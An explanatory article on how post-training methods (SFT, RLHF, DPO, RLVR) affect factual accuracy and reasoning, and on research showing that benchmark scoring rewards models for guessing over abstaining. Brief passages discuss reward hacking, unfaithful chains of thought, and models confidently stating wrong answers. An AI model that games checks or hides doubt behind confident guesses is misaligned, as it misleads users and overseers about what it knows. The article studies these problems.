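# Limits of RLHF and Supervised Fine-Tuning for Factual Accuracy and Reasoning in Language Models

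## How language models are trained after pretraining

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Developers then train the base model further to answer questions, follow instructions and work through problems. All of this later training is called post-training.

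Developers mainly use three methods to train language models after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given target answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns to score well on a reward derived from human comparisons of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, as with mathematics or code. Each method trains the model on a proxy for a good answer, and how much it improves factual accuracy or reasoning depends on how closely the proxy tracks them.

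### Factual accuracy and reasoning

Factual accuracy is the degree to which a model's claims about the world are true. Reasoning concerns what follows from what. For deductive arguments the standard is validity: an argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. Truth and validity come apart easily. Consider this argument:

> Every country's capital is its largest city. Canberra is the capital of Australia. So Canberra is the largest city in Australia.

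The argument is valid, but its first premise is false and so is its conclusion (Sydney and Melbourne are both far larger). Now consider another:

> Australia's national capital has a parliament house. Canberra has a parliament house. So Canberra is Australia's national capital.

The argument that Canberra is Australia's capital because it has a parliament house contains only true statements, but the reasoning is invalid. Sydney also has a parliament house, for the state of New South Wales, so the same reasoning would make Sydney the national capital. A model can make a factual error without a reasoning error, or vice versa, and a test that checks only final answers will miss the bad reasoning in this example.

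This section uses two questions to show what signal each stage of training provides. The first is "What is the capital of Australia?", where the correct answer is Canberra and the common wrong answer is Sydney. The second is a logic puzzle. On an island, every inhabitant either always tells the truth or always lies. Ann says, "Ben and I are both liars." Is Ben a truth-teller or a liar?

Ann cannot be a truth-teller, because then the statement that both are liars would be true and Ann would be a liar. So Ann is a liar, and the statement is false. Since Ann is a liar, Ben must be a truth-teller. It would be invalid to reach this answer by arguing that Ann's lie makes both halves of the statement false. An "and" statement is false if even one half is false, and if both halves were false here, Ann would not be a liar.

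### Pretraining

For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, pretraining minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. At each position one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and adds its negative logarithm to the total. A token with probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.6. Training nudges the weights, over and over, to bring the total down.

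This formula does not measure whether a statement is true. After the words "The capital of Australia is", most documents on the web continue with "Canberra" and a few with "Sydney". If the split were 95 to 5, the loss would be lowest for a model that gave the two cities probabilities of 95% and 5%. Models learn facts because true statements of them are common and consistent. Parametric knowledge is what a model can later recall from its weights, without search or supplied documents. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

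The training signal about whether reasoning is valid is even weaker. The web contains many puzzles with worked solutions, both valid and invalid, and the loss treats their tokens the same way. Training still indirectly favors learning to solve puzzles, because a model that can solve one will predict the last line of a correct solution better than a model that cannot.

A base model may also contain the answer to a question but fail to give it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of a base model that continues the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if writing a quiz.

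### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT deals with that problem by showing the model prompts together with the answers it should give. People write these target answers, or another model generates them. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y^*$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

This is the same loss as in pretraining, with the model written as $\pi_\theta$, as is usual in post-training. Apart from the data, the main difference is that developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers rather than questions.

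Training raises the probability of the target answer whether or not it is correct. If the target for the question about Australia's capital is "Sydney", training makes "Sydney" more likely, just as it would "Canberra". The accuracy of the training signal therefore depends entirely on the people or models that wrote the targets.

For the puzzle, the target would usually include a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The loss covers every token in this reasoning without weighting tokens by logical importance, so writing "thus" where the target has "so" can increase the loss as much as dropping a "not". If the shortcut solution were in the training data, the model would be trained to reproduce it just as it would the sound one.

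Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, bring out what kind of signal this is by rewriting SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning. Suppose that the model samples its own answers $y$. The direction in which SFT moves the weights is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

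The fraction acts as a reward. It is zero for everything except a word-for-word copy of the target, so if the target is the single word "Canberra", both "It's Canberra" and "Sydney" get a reward of zero. (In practice, "It's Canberra" will probably become more likely too, because the same weights produce both phrasings.) The reward for an exact copy is larger the less likely the model was to write it, so SFT pushes hardest towards the target answers to which the model gave the lowest probability.

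Imitation has another weakness, which Jiang and colleagues trace to older work on learning from demonstrations. During training, the model always continues from a correct prefix, the target so far, but in use it continues from its own text. If it wrongly writes "so both halves are false" in the middle of the puzzle, it must continue from a line that may be unlike anything in the training examples, and one error can lead to the next.

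### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF replaces the single target with a judgment about which answers are better. Its three-step recipe became standard with OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that work. The first step is SFT, as above.

In step two the developers collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. The SFT model writes several answers to the same prompt, and paid labelers rank them. (For InstructGPT each labeler ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs.) The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, $r(x, y)$. The link between these numbers and the labelers' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

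$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that a labeler prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is the logistic function $\sigma$ of answer 1's reward minus answer 2's. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training fits the reward model by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over all pairs, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

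The reward model predicts which of two answers a labeler will prefer from the difference between their rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so no particular score means "false". If a labeler compares two false answers, the reward model still learns to score the preferred one higher.

In step three the SFT model becomes the starting point, or reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

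$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the old one. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty is included because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, and a model that moves far enough from the old one will produce bad answers that receive high scores.

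The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities sum to one. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how RLHF acts on a fact. Suppose that the labelers do not check which city is the capital. They like a direct answer and dislike abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". With invented numbers and $\beta = 1$:

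| Answer | Starting model | Reward | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 60% | 2 | 66% |
| "Sydney" | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| "I don't know" | 10% | 0 | 1.5% |

The ratio of right to wrong answers stays at two to one, since the reward is the same for both. The model almost never abstains, and the false answer becomes slightly more common. If the labelers looked the capital up, "Canberra" would earn the higher reward and accuracy would be much better. The result depends on what the labelers know, what they check and what their instructions tell them to value. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to consider truthfulness, but gave priority to helpfulness to the user when criteria conflicted during training. In the final evaluations, they gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness.

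On the puzzle, a labeler might compare a sound derivation with the shortcut. Both end with the right answer, but the shortcut is shorter and reads more smoothly, so a labeler who misses the bad step may well prefer it. Even a labeler who spots the bad step cannot mark which sentence is wrong in this set-up, because the reward is one number for the whole answer.

### Direct preference optimization

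Running RLHF means training a separate reward model and then sampling from the language model throughout the reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes both. The derivation starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

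Next one puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The term with $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference. What remains is a loss that involves only the model, the reference model and the preference pairs. Divide the probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$ by the probability that the reference model gives to it, take the logarithm, multiply by $\beta$, and call the result $s(y)$. The loss then has the same form as the reward model's, with $s$ in place of $r$:

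$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

DPO changes the machinery and leaves the information as it was. For both the Australian question and the puzzle, the signal is still which of two answers somebody preferred. (Often that somebody is now another language model. Lambert notes that most of the popular datasets for DPO consist of such machine judgments.)

DPO can make a correct answer less likely even when it was the preferred one. The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided that the rejected one drops further. For example, if "Canberra" was preferred to "Sydney", DPO might lower the probability of both and raise that of answers outside the pair, such as "Melbourne". Lambert calls this preference displacement and says that its practical effect is not well understood.

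### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gave RLVR its name. It keeps the RLHF objective, KL penalty included, and swaps the learned reward model for a checking function:

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For mathematics problems, a checking function extracts the final answer and compares it with the known solution. For code, it runs tests. The model samples several answers to each question, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO (group relative policy optimization) makes the answers that passed more likely. Lambert explains that the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because all its samples score the same. Many developers have since dropped the KL penalty for this kind of training,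 since a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model.

On the puzzle, the program checks for "Ben tells the truth" and gives a reward of $\alpha$ if it finds it. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, so the sound derivation and the shortcut get the same reward. The exact solution of the objective multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so the two derivations keep the ratio they had in the starting model. Training across many problems can still favor valid reasoning. If a known liar says "Ben and Cal are both liars", the shortcut leads to the conclusion that both are truthful, which may be wrong, and a model that keeps using it will lose reward.

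A check avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but a solution can pass it without being genuinely correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) goes too far in claiming that checks effectively eliminate reward hacking (high scores without the intended work) because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. The same survey warns that some solutions pass verification but fail to generalize. The shortcut passes without being genuinely correct and without tricking the check. A formal proof checker would catch it by verifying every step, but someone would first have to put the puzzle and its solution into a formal language.

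*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also lists factual questions among the domains for RLVR, with a database lookup as the check. For the Australian question, the reward would then depend directly on correctness, with $\alpha$ for "Canberra" and 0 for either "Sydney" or "I don't know". A biography of several paragraphs can't be checked this way because it has no single final answer to look up.

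### The stages in combination

Developers rarely use these methods alone. The Tülu 3 models were trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR on roughly 30,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open-weight model that made RLVR famous, was trained with SFT on worked reasoning, then large-scale RLVR, then a second round of SFT, and finally reinforcement learning that mixed checks with reward models. By 2026, according to Lambert, several developers were training separate specialist models and then distilling them into one, which means training a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text it generates. Finding out which stage made a finished model more or less accurate than its base model therefore requires comparing versions of the model from before and after a single stage.

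### Terms for describing answers

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia with no sign of doubt, but usage varies. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, use the term for any plausible but incorrect content. Ouyang and colleagues use it for information that a model adds to a task, such as a summary, where everything should come from the supplied text. Neither definition establishes whether the model was honest, which would require comparing its answer with what it believes. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead because they saw no way to determine those beliefs. Similarly, a chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer, even if the written derivation is valid. Hu and colleagues call a chain of thought unfaithful when it diverges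 from the computation that produced the answer.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. The confidence may be a probability taken from the model's output or a figure the model states in words, and the two can differ. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 30% of the time and gives each answer 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated but mostly wrong, though users can tell from the low confidence that they should check its answers.

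For reasoning problems, researchers often let a model try more than once. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is the share solved in a single try. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1 - (1 - p)^k$. With $p = 0.1$, that is 10% for one try and 65% for ten. A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k means that the model can reach the right answer but does not do so reliably. Pass@k can be misleading when answers are easy to guess. The island puzzle has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50% on pass@1 and 99.9% on pass@10.

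## Why models guess, and why standard scoring rewards it

When a language model lacks a fact, it often gives a plausible answer instead of abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

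According to the paper, pretraining pushes a base model towards errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if every sentence in the training data is true. Post-training could remove those errors, but most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so developers who want high scores have a reason to let their models guess. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The final version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* and added an experiment on four frontier models.

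### From generating text to classifying it

A model that writes only true statements must in some way be able to tell them from false ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by using the language model as a classifier. Its error rate in classifying statements sets a lower bound on the error rate of the text it generates.

The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, such as all statements that give somebody's birthday. Some are valid (the set $V$) and the rest are errors (the set $E$). The training text follows a distribution $p$, which the proof assumes is free of errors. The base model has its own distribution $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$.

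Now imagine a test that asks of each text, "Is it valid?" Half of the items are valid texts, sampled from $p$. The other half are errors, picked uniformly at random from $E$. To use the language model as a classifier, one labels a text valid if $\hat p(x)$ is above $1/|E|$ and invalid otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items that get the wrong label. Theorem 1 is then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = \big|\hat p(T) - p(T)\big|,$$

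where $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold. The error rate is at least twice the classification error, minus two correction terms.

Suppose the training data omit one person's birthday. One date is valid and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels all 365 dates invalid. It misclassifies only the valid date, which makes up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. No date's probability exceeds the threshold, so $\delta = 0$. The theorem therefore puts the model's error rate at no less than $1 - 1/364$, or 99.73%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

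The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold is wrongly accepted by the classifier and adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the classification error, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. If these have total probability $q$ in the training distribution, they add $q/2$ to the classification error. When $\delta$ is small, about $q$ of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Little of that output can be valid, because there are only $|V|$ valid texts and each of those below the threshold has probability at most $1/|E|$, so the rest must be errors.

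The term $\delta$ is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining should make it small. Suppose 70% of a model's output is text above the threshold, but only 60% of real text is. Slightly scaling down the probabilities of those texts would then lower the pretraining loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so $\delta$ is zero for a model that has reached a minimum and is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

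Calibration here means that the model's output matches the training text, not that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. If training text normally gives a date when it mentions a birthday, then a model that says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person has a large $\delta$, even though it is not overconfident. A model that only recites its training documents makes no errors, but it also has a large $\delta$ because it gives all its probability to the part of the distribution that it saw.

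The other correction, $|V|/|E|$, is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. For a true-or-false question it equals 1, which makes the bound uninformative. Kalai and colleagues prove separately that, for multiple-choice questions with $C$ options, the error rate is at least $2(1 - 1/C)$ times the lowest classification error that any model of the same family could reach.

Besides missing facts, classification errors can come from a model that is badly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model reads the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which hides the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, spelled the word out letter by letter in its chain of thought and correctly answered 1. Reasoning can remove this kind of error, but it can't supply a fact that was never in the training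 data, such as a person's birthday.

### Facts seen once set a floor

A method devised by Alan Turing can estimate how much is missing from the training data. The chance that the next item in a sample will be new is about equal to the share of the sample made up of items that have occurred exactly once. If 1,000 mentions of birthdays include 200 people who come up only once, then roughly 20% of further mentions will be about people not mentioned in the first 1,000.

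Kalai and colleagues apply this to what they call arbitrary facts. Each question $c$ has a set of possible answers, and the correct one is random and independent of every other question, so that knowing one person's birthday is no help with another's. The training text either gives the correct answer or abstains. Among $N$ training examples, let $\text{sr}$ (the singleton rate) be the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once, divided by $N$. Then, whatever the training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

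$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives an example in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data. A base model should then get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The errors concern people who never appear in the data. A model can memorize a birthday it has seen once, and the share of birthdays seen once matters only because it indicates how many are missing from the data. The proof, in the paper's supplement, relies on training data carrying no information about an unseen answer. The proof can therefore treat the correct date as if it were drawn at random after training, and no algorithm can predict such a date better than chance.

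The "at least 20%" figure leaves out the formula's correction terms. With $\delta = 0$, the full formula gives a lower bound of only 7.7% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million.

A calibrated model can come close to this floor. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorizes every answer in the training data. For any other question, it abstains at the same rate as in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most a term that shrinks as $N$ grows. The algorithm also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated base model learns how often people abstain on a question, but people abstain when they lack the answer, and the model may lack answers to different questions.

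For a question like the capital of Australia, the singleton rate is close to zero because the web repeats the answer so often. The theorem's lower bound on errors is then also close to zero, which is consistent with models rarely getting capitals wrong. Rarity is a weaker explanation for made-up references to books and articles, which have been a prominent kind of hallucination even though authors' pages, CVs and other papers mention most publications many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles, compared with a database. Such additional errors do not contradict the theorem, since it gives only a lower bound, but they do mean that rare facts explain only part of the problem.

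In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once in training. They also confirmed the role of calibration by deliberately reducing it. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, in some cases halved the model's hallucinations.

The theorem extends a 2024 result by Kalai and Vempala that did not include prompts or abstention. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the older bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probable individual facts are. In the newer theorem, the terms that depend on $N$ shrink as the corpus grows, but it assumes that facts are independent and uniformly random, which few real facts are. A person's place of birth, for example, is partly predictable from their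 name and language.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

None of this constrains a finished assistant, because developers can train it to abstain, which gives up calibration in the theorem's sense. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala concludes that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates.

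Their explanation for why errors persist anyway starts with how benchmarks score answers. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct therefore has an expected score of $p$. Even a blind guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". This holds whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer, as long as some answer could be right.

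Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Model B gets 35 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 50.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | 60 | 15 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 35% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 40% | 70% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 per error | 40 − 60 = −20 | 35 − 15 = 20 |

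A leads by five points on accuracy, but B leads by forty when each error subtracts 1 point. The two models may contain the same factual knowledge. If B guessed on the 50 questions it abstained from and got one in ten right, it would add 5 right answers and 45 wrong ones, and its results would match A's.

With a penalty of $L$ points per error, the expected score for answering is $p - (1 - p)L$. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

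$$p > \frac{L}{1 + L}.$$

A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold.) In the example, A scores $40 - 60L$ and B scores $35 - 15L$, so B scores higher when $L$ is above 1/9. At $L = 1/9$, the confidence threshold is 10%, which is how often A's extra guesses are right.

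Exams have long used this rule. *Paper close reading: Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that until 2016 the SAT, an American college entrance test, took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. That penalty set the threshold for answering at 20%, the chance of guessing correctly among five options. Random guessing therefore gained nothing on average, but a student who could rule out even one option was better off guessing.

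A reward for abstaining can create the same incentive. If a correct answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention $t$, answering gives the higher expected score when $p > t$. A penalty of $L$ for an error corresponds to $t = L/(1+L)$. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gets the same effect by giving $1 - t$ for a correct answer, $-t$ for an error and 0 for abstaining. It stresses that such a rule creates an incentive without ensuring that the model knows its real chance of being right.

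### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Two real models show the same reversal as A and B. SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Wei and colleagues designed it to test whether models "know what they know" (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). It grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the ideal model does not attempt a question when it is not confident. Developers still often report accuracy as the headline figure.

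OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, compares o4-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, with the newer GPT-5-mini. Their accuracy was similar, at 24% for o4-mini and 22% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong and abstained on 1%, while GPT-5-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

When Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the *Nature* paper, they also tried telling both models to make their best guess, because only correct answers would earn credit.

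| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Once both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score without the instruction came from abstaining, not from knowing less. Its abstentions fell by about 62 percentage points, of which only 6 became correct answers and 56 became wrong ones. This change makes the model much worse for a user who takes answers at face value, but it raises the accuracy score.

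### How benchmarks score abstention

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from two leaderboards that combine existing tests (HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard) and two that run their own (SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge). Nine of the ten mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, mathematics problems, and SWE-bench, which scores a software patch by whether it passes the tests.

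The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, a model may lose points for abstaining. Under the grading instructions, a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way gets a 3 or 4, which would apply to "I don't know", while a fair reply that contains hallucinations can get a 5 or 6.

This survey of leaderboards as they stood in June 2025 is small, and the researchers made the selection themselves. They note that HELM's much larger collection includes some tests that accept "I don't know", such as a test of social bias in which the right answer is often that the text does not identify who committed a crime. But headline comparisons between models rely on far fewer tests. The researchers therefore doubt that publishing more hallucination benchmarks will help much, since a developer could do well on one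 of them and still lose ground on all the other tests.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this does not fill the gap, since a well-calibrated model can still give mostly wrong answers.

### An experiment with a consistency check

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test how a simple method for reducing hallucination fares under right-or-wrong scoring. A model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. If not, it returns "I don't know". The idea is that a model will repeat a fact it knows, while its guesses will vary.

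The table shows each model without the check and then with it. The error rates follow from the published accuracies and scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

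The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the four models. It also lowered every model's accuracy, by 3 to 13 points, because two answers can disagree even when the first is right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check for all four models, even though it improves all four scores when each error subtracts a point.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the researchers used default settings throughout, without trying to make the comparison fair. But the two scores conflict whichever models are tested, because any method that turns doubtful answers into abstentions will lose the doubtful answers that were right.

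### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing errors does not fully solve the problem, because the harm an error does depends on the situation. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up weight limit for an elevator could kill somebody. If a benchmark doesn't state its penalty, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and no single level of caution is best for every penalty.

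Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a prompt might include the rule that correct answers earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the prompt would include an instruction to make a best guess. They want existing benchmarks to adopt such rubrics so that abstaining when appropriate improves the scores developers already care about. Running a test with several different penalties would show whether a model can adjust how readily it answers to match the penalty, which they call behavioral calibration.

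A repeat of the SimpleQA experiment used open rubrics with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Announcing a penalty of 1 raised every model's score, even without the consistency check. GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 points per 100 questions, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. Adding the check raised all four models' scores further.

With a penalty of 0, abstaining has no benefit, so the researchers instead had the model choose the better of its two answers. This version of the check also improved accuracy, by one or two points. The result shows that generating a second answer can be useful under either scoring rule, but not that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

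At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check had negative scores. They would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the prompt had told it to answer only above 75%. (Model B in the example above has the same problem. Its answers are right 70% of the time, so at a penalty of 3 it scores −10.)

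Other researchers have found that models respond much less to announced penalties, or not at all. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports tests of 11 frontier models on grade-school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science, with penalties from 1 to 100. Abstentions stayed close to zero throughout, and the expected score soon fell below that of always abstaining.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models to state their confidence, to check whether their decisions followed from it. At a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only above 99% confidence. The ten models they report on in detail still answered almost everything, at confidence levels well below that, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence in deciding changed almost nothing. When the researchers applied the threshold themselves,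 keeping only answers with high enough stated confidence, every model's losses on Humanity's Last Exam shrank. GPT-5-mini's average went from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that divides out the size of the penalty. All ten averages stayed below zero, the score for never answering, so the stated confidence was somewhat informative but still too high.

It is unclear why the SimpleQA results were different. The rubrics in the *Nature* experiment described a reward for abstaining, while those in the other two studies described penalties, but Kalai and colleagues saw similar results when they tried penalties on a small scale. SimpleQA also tests obscure facts, whereas the other studies used many problems that a model can work through, and a model may be less likely to withhold a solution it has just written out.

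*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that the models it tested responded strongly to the mention of abstaining but hardly at all to the threshold. The main test covered 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by less than one percentage point.

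To rule out the possibility that these models just could not tell how likely they were to be right, Moon supplied the probability. Each prompt showed a candidate answer, stated how likely it was to be correct, and asked the model whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer at a threshold of 50% and withholds it at 90%. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. So, at least in this setting, they failed even at comparing two numbers in the prompt. Larger models may well do better, but a rise in abstentions under an open rubric does not by itself show that a model is weighing the stakes.

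These results show that announcing a penalty is no substitute for training a model to respond to it. They do not refute the proposal, which is about what developers should measure and reward.

### How far the argument reaches

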